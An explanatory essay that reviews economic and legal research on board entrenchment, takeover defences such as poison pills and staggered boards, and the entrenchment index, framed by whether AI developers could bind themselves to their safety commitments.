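# What research on entrenched boards implies for binding a company to its safety commitments

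## What entrenchment means and why economists object to it

In corporate governance, entrenchment is any arrangement that makes the people in control of a company, or a policy they chose, hard for others to remove later. Lawyers and economists have debated it since the 1960s, mostly in the context of American listed companies. They have mostly treated it as a problem, because managers who cannot lose their jobs may run the company for their own benefit. Developers of advanced AI have made safety commitments, promising to test, restrict, delay or halt a system under given conditions. Such a promise is worth little if the next board, or the same board under pressure from investors, can drop it at an ordinary meeting. Anyone who wants the promise to hold is therefore asking for a kind of entrenchment, and has to answer economists' objections to it.

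### Boards, bids and defences

Shareholders own a company and usually have one vote for each share, but they elect a board of directors to oversee the business. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the company. Two documents set the rules: the charter, which is the founding document the company files with the state where it incorporates, and the bylaws, which contain more detailed rules on meetings and elections. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board has to propose a charter amendment and a majority of the shares has to approve it, as Zeng explains in *The Calculus of Shareholders' Consent*. Britain, Germany and France do not require the board's approval, so a clause that protects directors is harder for shareholders to remove in Delaware than in Britain.

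An outsider who wants to buy a company normally negotiates with its board. If the board refuses, the outsider can offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders (a tender offer) or ask them to vote for rival candidates for the board (a proxy fight). A takeover that goes ahead against the board's wishes is called hostile, and takeover defences are meant to prevent it. Karpoff and Wittry (2022), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, define these defences as charter or bylaw provisions, board actions or state laws that overtly raise the cost of an unsolicited bid. Without the word "overtly", the definition would cover almost anything that makes a company more valuable, because that also makes it more expensive to buy.

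Some defences limit what shareholders can do by voting. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes or more, to approve a merger or change the bylaws. Other provisions stop shareholders from calling a special meeting, so a challenger must wait for the annual meeting. On a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, stand for election each year. A challenger therefore needs two annual meetings to win a majority of a nine-member board, even if it wins all three seats up for election each time.

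A poison pill is a plan that dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set shareholding without the board's consent. The threshold is usually 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Cato Institute (2007), and the plan typically lets every shareholder except the bidder buy two shares for the price of one. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each and a bidder acquires 15 of them. The holders of the other 85 may now buy two new shares for a total of 10 for every share they own. If all of them do, the company takes in 850 and has 270 shares worth about 6.85 each. The bidder's stake falls from 15 per cent to under 6, and its value from 150 to about 103. Bidders therefore stop short of the threshold. A board can cancel its own pill, so a bidder can get around it by electing directors who will cancel it, but a staggered board delays that by a year or more. According to the Cato Institute, managers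 who have both defences have almost complete discretion to resist a takeover.

Karpoff and Wittry report that over 99 per cent of large American companies have at least one of the six devices that researchers most often count, but correcting misclassified data lowers the figure to 97 per cent for 2007 to 2016. Among companies that went public between 1997 and 2011, the figure was 92 per cent.

### People and policies

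All of these defences protect people. A staggered board, for example, keeps certain directors in their seats but doesn't limit what they decide. Self-binding protects the content of a decision, whoever holds office, because a board deliberately limits what it or its successors may later decide. A charter clause that forbade a company to sell a certain product would bind the directors who wrote it as firmly as their successors. Protecting directors is a poor substitute for self-binding, because a board that nobody can remove is still free to reverse its own policy next month.

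Policy locks are rare in listed companies. *Self-Binding Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by Northwestern University law professor Dhruv Aggarwal, notes that the charters of Boeing and Google run to seven and eleven pages and permit "any lawful act or activity" open to a corporation. Boeing's has no policy that responds to its recent accidents, and Google's has none on data privacy. Aggarwal would like companies to write such substantive policies into their charters or bylaws, so that shareholders could sue over a breach. Aggarwal reads Delaware law as already allowing this and sees managers as the obstacle, because they are reluctant to expose themselves to lawsuits. The proposal relies on large institutional investors to press them.

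Almost everything economists have measured concerns the entrenchment of people, so applying that evidence to a promise requires a separate argument.

### Agency costs and the threat of a takeover

The economists' objection rests on a model of a manager who spends too much on the office. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would want. Agency cost is the value that owners lose in this way, and it has three components: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding, and the "residual loss" that remains after both.

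When a company spends a dollar on thicker carpets for its manager, a manager who owns the whole company loses the full dollar, while one who owns 95 per cent loses only 95 cents. The second manager will therefore keep spending until the last dollar of carpet brings just 95 cents' worth of personal enjoyment. At a stake of 2 per cent, the manager loses only two cents of each dollar. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such perks were the largest loss. A manager with a small stake also has less reason to take the trouble to find and learn about new ventures, and that can cost the company far more than perks do.

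Who bears this loss depends on what buyers of the shares expect. Suppose a company would be worth 100 under a sole owner, but will be worth 90 once the founder has sold 40 per cent and begun to overspend. Buyers who foresee the overspending pay 40 per cent of 90, which is 36. The founder keeps shares worth 54, for a total of 90, and so bears the whole loss of 10. Jensen and Meckling prove the general case. If α is the share the founder keeps and V′ is the company's reduced value, the founder's wealth after the sale is (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′. The founder also enjoys the perks, which offset some of the loss. The founder therefore has a reason to accept limits before selling, if limits raise the price. The result holds only if buyers foresee the loss, so it doesn't protect people who bought before anyone thought of the new defence.

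This model leaves out dismissal. Jensen and Meckling assume that outside shares carry no votes, and they leave the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper. Henry Manne had already written about dismissal in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), which treated control of a company as a valuable asset traded in its own market. Poor management pushes the share price down. The further the price falls below what better managers could achieve, the more an outsider can gain by buying the company and replacing its managers. Managers who know this have a reason to keep the price up, which benefits even small shareholders who never attend a meeting. Manne stated openly that his argument assumes a high correlation between the efficiency of a company's managers and its share price.

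Researchers still dispute whether takeovers discipline managers. Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, reviewed several hundred papers and found plenty of evidence that they do. Targets of hostile bids tended to have low market values for their assets and had often wasted spare cash on projects that lost money. Buyouts with borrowed money significantly improved the companies' performance. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a later review of the empirical literature, concludes instead that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". The strength of the case against entrenchment depends on which review is right, because if the threat of a takeover disciplines nobody, blocking takeovers costs shareholders little beyond the premium on the bids that boards refuse.

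### One refused bid

That premium can be large, but a manager might still turn it down. Suppose a company is worth 100 and a bidder offers 130. The premium of 30 per cent is about the average in the takeovers that economists had studied by the early 1980s. The chief executive owns 2 per cent of the shares, expects to lose the job if the sale goes through, and values the job at 5. The sale would bring the chief executive 2 per cent of the extra 30, or 0.6, which is less than the job is worth. The chief executive therefore refuses if the rules allow it, and the other shareholders forgo 29.4.

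With a 2 per cent stake, the chief executive would break even only if the premium reached 250, which would mean an offer of 350 for a company worth 100. Alternatively, the chief executive would need a stake of nearly 17 per cent. It would be cheaper to pay the chief executive a little over 4.4 to leave. Manne had discussed such side payments, which companies now call golden parachutes. Many researchers count them as a takeover defence, but Karpoff and Wittry find that most of the evidence suggests they make acquisitions easier.

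The example assumes that 130 is the best price the shareholders will ever be offered. If the refusal leads a second bidder to offer 150, the shareholders are better off, even if the chief executive refused only to protect their own job. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone whether it will hurt or help shareholders.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel drew the strictest conclusion from this in a 1981 article on how a target's management should respond to a tender offer. They wanted managers to stay passive, which they considered best for society as a whole, as Hannes notes in *Private Benefits of Control, Antitakeover Defenses and the Perils of Federal Intervention*. Resistance may win a higher price once, they argued, but bidders who expect it will put less effort into looking for badly run companies, which weakens the threat of takeover even for managements that never receive an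 offer. Bebchuk (2002), in *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers*, accepts that shareholders may sell into a poor offer because they fear being left behind. He would therefore require a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote, and he argues that boards should have no veto once that safeguard is in place.

Four objections to entrenchment recur in this literature. First, the board benefits from its own protection, so its reasons for wanting that protection deserve suspicion. Second, directors become less accountable, because shareholders who cannot remove a director have lost their main means of making one listen. Third, the arrangement stays in place despite new information, even if the directors turn out worse than expected or a bidder finds a better use for the assets. Fourth, the protection outlasts the reason for it. Zeng calls the charter a company's constitution but adds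 that it is no "suicide pact", since its members can amend it when circumstances change. A company may answer one objection and still face the others. Giving the veto to somebody with no job at stake, for example, would deal with the self-interest, but the company could still be stuck with a rule that made sense ten years earlier but no longer does.

### Why shareholders might want it

Earlier defenders of boards argued that shareholders are poorly equipped to decide on a sale of the company and should leave it to the directors. Kahan and Rock (2003), in *Corporate Constitutionalism*, start instead from what shareholders themselves might choose. They accept that managers have their own interests, but argue that shareholders who know this might still choose to entrench the board as a precommitment, which binds them in advance and may leave them better off as a group later.

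Someone selling a valuable asset needs to know the lowest price they would accept, but the profit comes from what Kahan and Rock call a selling strategy, which includes choosing when to sell, soliciting rival offers, haggling, rejecting a bid or pretending not to be interested. Thousands of scattered shareholders cannot do this, because each can only accept or decline the offer they are given. A board can bargain for them if the bidder cannot bypass it, so the power to refuse a bid is part of what makes the board useful as a negotiator.

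Their example is the soap maker Neutrogena. The company put itself up for sale in 1991, when its shares were at around $20, but its chief executive, Lloyd Cotsen, was dissatisfied with the interest and withdrew it. Three years later Johnson & Johnson bought it for $35.25 a share. But Cotsen was also the controlling shareholder, so he stood to gain more from a better price than the manager with 2 per cent does. The case supports the value of a selling strategy but doesn't show whether an ordinary board can be trusted with one.

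This view relies heavily on shareholder consent. Shareholders accept a defence by voting for it or by buying shares in a company that already has it, and Kahan and Rock want courts and legislators to generally respect that decision. They criticise both established camps for abandoning shareholders' judgement whenever shareholders make choices the camp disagrees with. They conclude that neither theory nor evidence justifies forcing board veto or shareholder choice on every company.

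Changed circumstances are a problem for the defense of precommitment. Some companies adopted staggered boards before the courts approved the poison pill. The pill then turned a moderate protection into a very strong one, though shareholders had never voted for the combination. Kahan and Rock oppose a general release of shareholders by the courts, but they see a plausible case for narrow legislation that would release them with little loss of commitment value. So even defenders of precommitment take seriously the objection that a protection can remain in force after the bargain behind it no longer holds.

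### How researchers measure the effect

Reasoning alone cannot settle the dispute, because both sides describe real effects and the net effect could be positive or negative. Researchers therefore try to measure the net effect, mainly using two measures. One is Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets, though in practice researchers usually use the assets' book value. A company with a market value of 150 and a book value of assets of 100 has a q of 1.5. If companies with a given defence have a lower q than similar companies without it, the defence may be destroying value.

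An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the market and other standard risk factors do not explain. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls by 3 per cent on a day when the market falls by 1 per cent, its abnormal return is minus 2 per cent. Researchers look for abnormal returns around the day a company announces a defence or a court rules on one. The method captures only the effect of news that investors did not already expect, as they judged it that day. Both measures also count only value to shareholders, so a policy that cost investors money but spared the public a disaster would look like a failure on either.

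A worse problem with comparing q across companies is that companies choose their own defences. A badly run company with a low share price is an obvious takeover target, so its managers have good reason to adopt defences, and the low value then comes before the defence. Hannes describes the opposite pattern among companies going public. On this argument, founders with the most promising businesses value control most, so they adopt defences more often, and their high valuations hide any harm the defences do.

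Suppose that a defence lowers q by 0.1 at any company that adopts it, and that without it weak companies would have a q of 1.0 and strong ones 1.5. If only weak companies adopt it, a researcher will compare 0.9 with 1.5 and find a gap six times the true effect. If only strong companies adopt it, the researcher will compare 1.4 with 1.0, and the defence will appear to raise q by 0.4. Published studies do disagree about the direction of the effect. Earlier studies linked staggered boards to lower company value, while Cremers and Sepe, with thirty-four years of data, reached the opposite conclusion. Karpoff and Wittry take the mixed results as a sign that the costs and benefits of defences differ between companies and over a single company's life. They therefore treat a count of a company's defences as a measure of how well it deters takeovers, not of how well it is governed.

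Economists usually address this problem with a natural experiment, an outside event such as a law or ruling that changes some companies and not others. Suppose a state law gives every company incorporated there a new defence. Their average q falls from 1.5 to 1.3, while that of similar companies elsewhere falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The first group's q would probably have fallen by 0.1 without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining drop of 0.1. Because no company chose the defence, a company's earlier strength or weakness should not distort the result. Real events are seldom so clean. Karpoff and Wittry point out that some companies lobbied for the state takeover laws that covered them, and that most states let companies opt out. Where that happened, companies were again choosing their own protection.

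## The entrenchment index and its link to company value

The most widely used measure of entrenchment comes from research without a natural experiment. Economists counted the defences at well over a thousand large American companies and compared the companies' market values and share returns. Companies choose most of their own defences, so these comparisons can mislead in the ways already described.

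### A count of 24 provisions

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) scored each company on what they called the Governance Index. Their data came from the Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC), which published listings of takeover defences for institutional investors. The listings covered 24 provisions, some in companies' own documents and some in state law. A company receives one point for each provision that weakens shareholder rights, so a higher score means weaker rights. Secret ballots and cumulative voting, which lets a large minority concentrate its votes on one candidate, help shareholders, so a company gets a point for each one it lacks. The index records only whether a provision is present, so a rule that requires 55 per cent of the votes to approve a merger counts as much as one that requires 90 per cent.

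Gompers and colleagues then compared the two ends of the scale. A dollar invested in September 1990 in the companies with scores of 5 or less grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, while a dollar in those with scores of 14 or more grew to $3.39. Some of that gap could reflect differences in the kinds of company in each group, so they applied a standard four-factor model, which removes the return that an investor could have earned from the market as a whole, from small companies, from companies with a low price relative to book value, and from shares that had recently risen. An abnormal return of about 0.7 per cent a month, or 8.5 per cent a year, remained. Higher scores were also associated with lower values of Tobin's q, by 0.022 per point in 1990 and 0.114 per point in 1999.

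Three explanations fitted these results. The provisions might have raised agency costs by more than investors expected in 1990. Managers might have foreseen poor results and protected themselves, or the provisions might have been common at companies that did badly for other reasons. Gompers and colleagues found some support for higher agency costs, because high-scoring companies spent more on capital projects than others in their industries. They found no evidence that managers had foreseen the decline. Other observable characteristics of the companies accounted for up to a third of the gap in performance. Without a natural experiment, they made no strong claim about cause.

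### Picking six provisions

A total out of 24 cannot show which provisions matter. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, suspected that a few provisions accounted for the whole result, and looked for the ones that shareholders opposed. At American companies in the 2003 and 2004 meeting seasons, non-binding shareholder resolutions against staggered boards passed in 91 per cent of votes, those against poison pills in 72 per cent and those against golden parachutes in 62 per cent. Resolutions against supermajority rules for mergers, charter amendments and bylaw amendments, counted together, passed every time. Of the remaining 18 provisions, 13 attracted no resolutions. Only one, the lack of cumulative voting, attracted many, and those resolutions passed in just 7 per cent of votes. Bebchuk and colleagues also interviewed six leading takeover lawyers to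 check whether their list was plausible.

The votes took place at the end of the period the study covers. Bebchuk and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it gave shareholders time to learn which provisions mattered. But it also makes the test less independent. If shareholders came to oppose certain provisions because companies with them performed badly in the 1990s, a link between those provisions and poor performance in that decade is less surprising. A list drawn up in 1990 would have allowed a stricter test.

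The entrenchment index is the number of provisions on this list that a company has, from 0 to 6. The table gives the share of companies in the IRRC data that had each provision.

| Provision | What it does | 1990 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Prevents shareholders from replacing a majority of directors in one year | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Limit on bylaw amendments | Stops a simple majority of shareholders from changing the bylaws | 14.5% | 23.2% |
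| Limit on charter amendments | Stops a simple majority of shareholders from changing the charter | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Supermajority for mergers | Requires more than a simple majority to approve a merger | 39.0% | 32.3% |
| Poison pill | Dilutes a buyer who passes a set shareholding without the board's consent | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Golden parachute | Pays executives who lose their jobs after a change of control | 53.3% | 70.2% |

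Limits on bylaw amendments matter because a board can place defences in the bylaws. In *Chesapeake v. Shore*, a Delaware court found that a company's requirement of approval from two thirds of all outstanding shares for an amendment made it practically impossible for outside shareholders to remove such defences. The rules on mergers and charter amendments matter after a bidder has won control of the board. If a merger needs two thirds of the votes, the old managers and their allies can still block it with 34 per cent.

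Golden parachutes are the most doubtful entry in the index, since they seem to make acquisitions easier. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but argue that executives with golden parachutes also have less to fear from a takeover and may work less hard to avoid one.

### Scoring one company

Harrow Tools, an invented manufacturer, has nine directors. Shareholders elect three of them each year, so Harrow has a staggered board and scores one point. A simple majority can amend the bylaws and the charter, so neither document adds a point. A merger needs two thirds of the votes, which adds a second point. The chief executive is contractually entitled to three years' salary if a takeover costs them the job, which adds a third. Harrow has no poison pill, so its final score is 3.

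Harrow also stops shareholders from calling special meetings and does not allow cumulative voting. Both would add points on the 24-provision index, but neither counts towards the entrenchment index. The most common entrenchment score in 2002 was 3, which 27 per cent of companies had. Well under 1 per cent scored 6, so Bebchuk and colleagues merged them with the companies that scored 5. Very large companies tended to have low scores. Of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion in 2002, only one scored above 3. Nobody had ever made a hostile bid for a company of that size, so their managers had little need for defences.

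### The link with Tobin's q

To estimate how much company value changes with each point on the index, Bebchuk and colleagues used 8,015 observations, each covering one company in one year between 1992 and 2002. Their regression compared companies with different scores while holding other measured characteristics constant. These included size, age, profitability, debt, investment, research spending, insiders' shareholdings, industry, whether the company was incorporated in Delaware, and how many other IRRC provisions it had. The outcome was the logarithm of q, adjusted for the company's industry.

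The table below shows how companies at each score differed from companies with a score of 0. One column compares different companies, and the next follows the same companies as their scores changed. The last gives the average monthly share return from September 1990 to December 1999, with every company counted equally and no adjustment for risk.

| Score | Log q, between companies | Log q, same company over time | Monthly return, 1990s |
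|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 1.74% |
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.056 | 1.72% |
| 2 | −0.146 | −0.065 | 1.59% |
| 3 | −0.155 | −0.077 | 1.46% |
| 4 | −0.206 | −0.104 | 1.40% |
| 5 or 6 | −0.282 | −0.107 | 1.26% |

If the figures comparing companies are read as ordinary differences in logarithms, q is about 9 per cent lower at a score of 1 than at 0, and about 25 per cent lower at 5 or 6. Value falls at every step, but unevenly. The first point is associated with a drop of 0.092 on the log scale, and the move from 2 to 3 with a further drop of only 0.009. The index gives every provision the same weight and ignores how they combine, although a poison pill is much more powerful alongside a staggered board. Bebchuk and colleagues defend equal weights as the standard and simplest method, and leave better methods to later research.

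They also ran the regressions without logarithms, which makes the result easier to apply to Harrow. On average over the 11 years, each point on the index was associated with a q about 0.10 lower. Harrow's three points are therefore associated with a q about 0.3 lower than a similar company with none. If the book value of its assets is $100 million, that is a difference of about $30 million in market value. The yearly estimates ranged from 0.03 per point in 1992 to 0.33 in 1999, at the height of the technology boom. The main regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in q, so nobody could predict the value of a real company like Harrow from its score.

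Each of the six provisions was associated with lower q, even after controlling for the other 23 provisions. The association was strongest for supermajority merger rules and limits on bylaw amendments, and weakest for golden parachutes and staggered boards. Bebchuk and colleagues warn against reading much into this ranking, because companies with one provision often have others, which makes their effects hard to separate.

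The results for the other 18 provisions suggest that not every restriction on shareholders lowers value. As a group, these provisions had a small positive link with q in the comparison between companies and no significant link in the comparison over time. Seventeen of them showed no significant negative effect in any of the four tests that Bebchuk and colleagues ran on each. The exception was the pension parachute, which stops a buyer from using surplus pension money to pay for the takeover. Its results were mixed, and only 1 per cent of companies had one by 2002. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that long lists of provisions mostly add noise. They had in mind the ratings that advisory firms sell to investors, one of which covered more than 600 items.

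### The portfolio tests

The researchers used share returns to test whether an investor could have profited from the scores by buying every company with a score of 0 and selling short every company with a score of 5 or 6. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, and so gains if the price falls. The researchers updated the two groups whenever the IRRC published new listings, and applied the same four-factor adjustment as before.

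Between September 1990 and December 2003, the strategy earned an abnormal return of 0.60 per cent a month, or about 7 per cent a year, with companies weighted equally, and 0.84 per cent a month with companies weighted by market value. Because few companies have extreme scores, the researchers also tried buying those with scores of 0 to 2 and selling short those with 3 or more. The returns fell to 0.27 and 0.37 per cent a month but remained statistically significant. When they sorted companies by the other 18 provisions instead, none of 16 strategies produced a significant return.

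An abnormal return does not measure how much a provision harms a company. If investors already know that entrenchment reduces a company's value from 100 to 90, they will pay 90 and earn a normal return despite the harm. The strategy earns an abnormal return only if prices at the start failed to reflect what investors later came to believe, or if it carries a risk that the model leaves out. For this reason, Bebchuk and colleagues consider the results on q potentially more informative about harm than those on returns.

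### Which came first

Because low value may come before the defences, Bebchuk and colleagues compared companies' scores in 1990 with their values from 1998 to 2002. A fall in value in 1998 cannot have caused defences that a company already had in 1990. Each additional point in 1990 was associated with a log q 0.024 lower in the later period. Bad managers in 1990 might still have been responsible for both the defences and the later low value, so the researchers also held q in 1990 constant. The difference shrank to 0.017 per point but remained significant. The shortfall in value no longer grew steadily with the score, since companies that scored 4 in 1990 did worse than those that scored 5 or 6.

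The comparison over time, in the second column of figures above, deals with the problem differently, by removing any lasting difference between companies, such as a weak brand or a poor location. The estimate per point then fell from 0.044 to 0.020, which suggests that lasting differences accounted for more than half of the original link. The remaining link depends mainly on provisions that companies often changed during these years, such as golden parachutes and limits on bylaw amendments, rather than on staggered boards, which they seldom changed. And a board that expects trouble can award its executives golden parachutes without a shareholder vote, just as the company's value begins to fall.

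These tests make it unlikely that low values in 1990 explain the whole link. They cannot rule out that managers adopted defences because they foresaw a decline not yet reflected in the share price, although Gompers and colleagues had looked for signs of this and found none. Lehn, Patro and Zhao argued in 2006 that low values in the early 1980s could not have resulted from entrenchment, because most companies then had few defences. Bebchuk and colleagues replied that scores already varied significantly between companies then, even if the average was low.

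They also argue that causation can run in both directions, because defences adopted when a company's value is low may keep it low by preventing a takeover that would have raised it. This is plausible, but we would see the same data if the defences had no effect. In the abstract of their 2004 working paper, they mentioned "suggestive evidence" that the provisions cause lower value. In the published version, they say their evidence is consistent with such an effect but does not establish it.

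### The gap in returns closes

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, repeated the portfolio tests with later data. In the 1990s, buying companies with a score of 0 and selling short those with 5 or more earned 1.23 per cent a month when companies were weighted by market value, and 0.60 per cent when they were weighted equally. From 2000 to 2008, neither return was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 24-provision index showed the same pattern. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang estimated that the opportunity to earn these returns disappeared around October 2001.

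The researchers attribute this to investors learning how these defences affect companies. Boards had acquired many of their defences during the 1980s, while courts were still deciding how far they could use them, so in 1990 nobody had much experience of the consequences. Newspaper coverage of corporate governance and shareholder resolutions on the subject rose sharply in the early 2000s. If investors were learning, companies' results should also have stopped surprising them, so the researchers looked at share prices around earnings announcements. Until the end of 2001, companies with low scores tended to produce more pleasant surprises than companies with high scores. After that the difference disappeared. Stock analysts' forecasts followed a similar pattern.

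This part of the evidence is contested. Core, Guay and Rusticus found no statistically significant difference in the market's reactions to earnings announcements in the 1990s. Bebchuk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's sample, its use of the 24-provision index and the extra weight it gave to large companies. The timing is also hard to interpret, since the technology boom ended and the Enron and WorldCom scandals broke at about the same time, but the results held when the researchers left out technology companies. They also tested whether the original returns were a reward for a risk missing from the four-factor model, but none of three additional factors fully explained both the gap and its disappearance.

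The link with q persisted and, if anything, grew stronger from 2002 to 2008. The learning explanation predicts this, because prices that fully reflect a defect stay low without falling further. But it also means that the returns provide evidence about only one decade. For later years, the case against the six provisions depends on q, and the direction of causation between the provisions and q is still unresolved.

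### Defences that shareholders approved

*What Matters in Governance?* (2017), a post by Cremers, Masconale and Sepe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, later challenged the index's link to q. It used data from 1978 to 2008 and divided the six provisions by who can adopt them. Poison pills, golden parachutes and supermajority rules for bylaw amendments, which boards can introduce on their own, were associated with lower company value. Staggered boards and supermajority rules for mergers and charter amendments, which need shareholder approval, were associated with higher value.

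If these results are right, a company's total score on the entrenchment index reveals little about its value. Harrow scores 3, with two provisions that shareholders had to approve and one that its board could adopt alone. Another company could also score 3 with a poison pill, a golden parachute and a limit on bylaw amendments, but the results suggest that the two should differ in value.

Cremers and colleagues explain the difference much as Kahan and Rock explained precommitment. Shareholders who see a bad year cannot tell whether the managers have failed or invested in something that will take longer to pay off. If shareholders can dismiss the board at once, managers will avoid slow projects, and employees and suppliers will hesitate to tie themselves to the company. Shareholders who approve a defence commit themselves to waiting. In line with this, the approved defences were worth more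 at companies that did more long-term innovation or depended more on investments by employees and customers.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, by contrast, found that all six provisions, including the three that need approval, had a negative link with q, though only for 1992 to 2002. Data covering longer periods have not always supported the critics either. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang point to a 2010 study in which Cremers himself and Ferrell found an especially strong association between governance and returns before 1990. They also found that the link with q persisted from 2000 to 2006.

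Selection could also explain the new pattern. A board can adopt a pill in the week its share price collapses, so low value may lead to the provisions that boards control, rather than result from them. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell suspected this of pills and golden parachutes. For provisions that need a vote, the bias may be in the opposite direction, since shareholders are more likely to protect a board they already trust. The result for staggered boards most directly reverses Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell's conclusion, and there is a large literature on those boards.

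### Errors in the data

By March 2017 more than 300 studies had used the entrenchment index, so mistakes in the underlying listings could have spread widely. Gompers and colleagues had warned from the start that the IRRC's listings were a noisy measure. The IRRC did not update every company in each edition, and it inferred some provisions from other filings when it lacked a company's charter. But Gompers and colleagues saw no reason to suspect a systematic bias. This mattered because random errors usually make a real link look weaker than it is.

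In *Corporate Governance Data and Measures Revisited*, Larcker, Reiss and Xiao (2017) recoded the provisions for 1990 to 2002 from the original documents and found mistakes, especially for golden parachutes and supermajority rules. Tom Kirchmaier, who discussed the work at a conference, found the case convincing, particularly for the early years. Such errors matter most for comparisons over time. If the IRRC missed a golden parachute in one edition and recorded it in the next, the company appears to have become more entrenched when nothing has changed.

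Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled three decades of corporate charters, covering about 3,000 companies according to ProMarket (2021). *Cleaning Corporate Governance* reports an error rate of more than 80 per cent in the 24-provision index. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between good governance and high returns. The 80 per cent figure does not apply to the entrenchment index, which has only six provisions and so fewer chances for error. If 7 per cent of all entries were wrong at random, about 82 per cent of companies would have at least one error among 24 provisions, but only about 35 per cent would have one among six.

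Karthaus, von Meyerinck and Schmid (2021) checked the entrenchment index data from ISS, a large adviser to institutional investors, against other databases, built a corrected index and reran the analyses of three well-known studies. *Consequences of Data Errors for the Validity of the E-index* reports that the errors had substantially exaggerated the negative link with company value and led to wrong conclusions about operating performance and analysts' forecasts. Random errors would normally have made the link look weaker, which suggests that these were not harmless noise. A smaller negative link may still exist, but the effect sizes in the original regressions are unsafe to quote as estimates of how much a provision lowers company value.

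### The pill a board can adopt overnight

A board can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, even after a hostile bid has arrived. Legal scholar John Coates argued in 2000 that every company therefore has a "shadow pill". If Harrow's board adopted an actual pill, the company's score would rise from 3 to 4, which corresponds to a further drop of 0.051 in log q in the table above. Yet the board could have blocked a bid almost as easily before adopting the pill.

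Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell reply that having a pill in place still matters. Institutional investors dislike pills, yet more than half of companies kept one, so their boards must have expected some benefit. Takeover lawyers whom the three authors interviewed said that an existing pill stops an outsider from quietly buying a large block of shares on the market. News Corporation, for example, had to adopt one hastily after the investor John Malone unexpectedly moved to increase his stake. The lawyers added that an existing pill spares directors a decision during a bid and signals to bidders that the board will resist.

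This reply justifies recording whether a company has a pill, but it changes what the record means. A company without a pill may be almost as well protected as one with it. Whether a company has one depends partly on how worried its board is about a bid, and boards of companies with low values have more reason to worry. The more the index reflects directors' fears, the less its link with q can show about the effects of protection. The same problem affects golden parachutes to some extent, since boards often grant executives a payment after a bid has been made, though the payment is then harder to justify. Provisions that need a shareholder vote are a better guide to how protected a board is, but the evidence on how they affect company value is the most divided.

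### What a score leaves out

The index counts six protections for the people who run a company and doesn't measure whether the company has lasting policies. A company that wrote a strict limit on its products into its charter would still score 0 if its directors had none of the six protections.

Two of the provisions can also protect a policy. A limit on bylaw amendments protects whatever the bylaws contain from shareholders, but not from directors. A supermajority rule for charter amendments comes closer to letting a company bind itself, because even a board that wants to drop a policy from the charter needs the agreement of the holders of far more than half of the votes. Only about 3 per cent of the companies in the IRRC data had such a rule. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell linked it to lower company value, while Cremers and colleagues linked it to higher value.

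Tobin's q reflects the effect of these protections on shareholders only, so even a reliable estimate that a provision lowered q by 5 per cent would not show whether the provision did more harm than good overall. Assessing any benefits to employees, customers or the public would require other evidence.

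## Staggered boards in Massachusetts, Delaware and the long-run data

Staggered boards are easier to study than poison pills because a company without a staggered board is in fact less protected, since its directors usually cannot adopt one overnight. Legislators in Massachusetts in 1990 and judges in Delaware in 2010 also changed the strength of this protection without asking the companies affected. Critics and defenders of entrenchment both draw their best evidence from staggered boards but reach opposite conclusions.

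### A discount of 17 per cent

Critics of staggered boards began by comparing American companies that had them with similar companies that did not. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) found that the companies with staggered boards had substantially lower values of q. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, put the difference at roughly 17 per cent, which would lower a q of 1.5 to about 1.25.

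Bebchuk and Cohen also compared staggered boards set up in charters with those set up in bylaws. Shareholders can delete a bylaw, but not a charter provision, without the board's agreement, so if staggered boards lower a company's value, those in charters should lower it more. Bebchuk and Cohen found that staggered boards in charters were more strongly associated with lower value. They described their evidence on causation as only suggestive, because companies that entrench their boards in the charter may also differ in other ways.

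Other researchers doubted that the harm could be so large. Bates, Becher and Lemmon estimated in 2008 that removing the deterrent effect of staggered boards on takeovers would raise company value by only 1.1 per cent. Amihud and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of replacing inefficient managers can hardly account for Bebchuk and Cohen's figure. The 1.1 per cent estimate leaves out any loss from managers who work less hard because they feel safe, but that loss would have to be many times the loss from missed takeovers to explain the difference.

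### The Massachusetts law of 1990

In March 1990 the British company BTR made a hostile offer of $75 a share for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer of sandpaper and ceramics. The offer was 50 per cent above the share price a month earlier. Norton had a poison pill but no staggered board, so BTR set out to replace the directors at the next annual meeting. Norton's managers asked the state legislature for help, warning of layoffs and cuts in research. In April the legislature met in an emergency session and passed a law that gave every company incorporated in Massachusetts a staggered board. A board could opt out, and could opt back in at any time, even after receiving a bid. Shareholders had to wait two years before they could vote to opt out, and then needed a supermajority.

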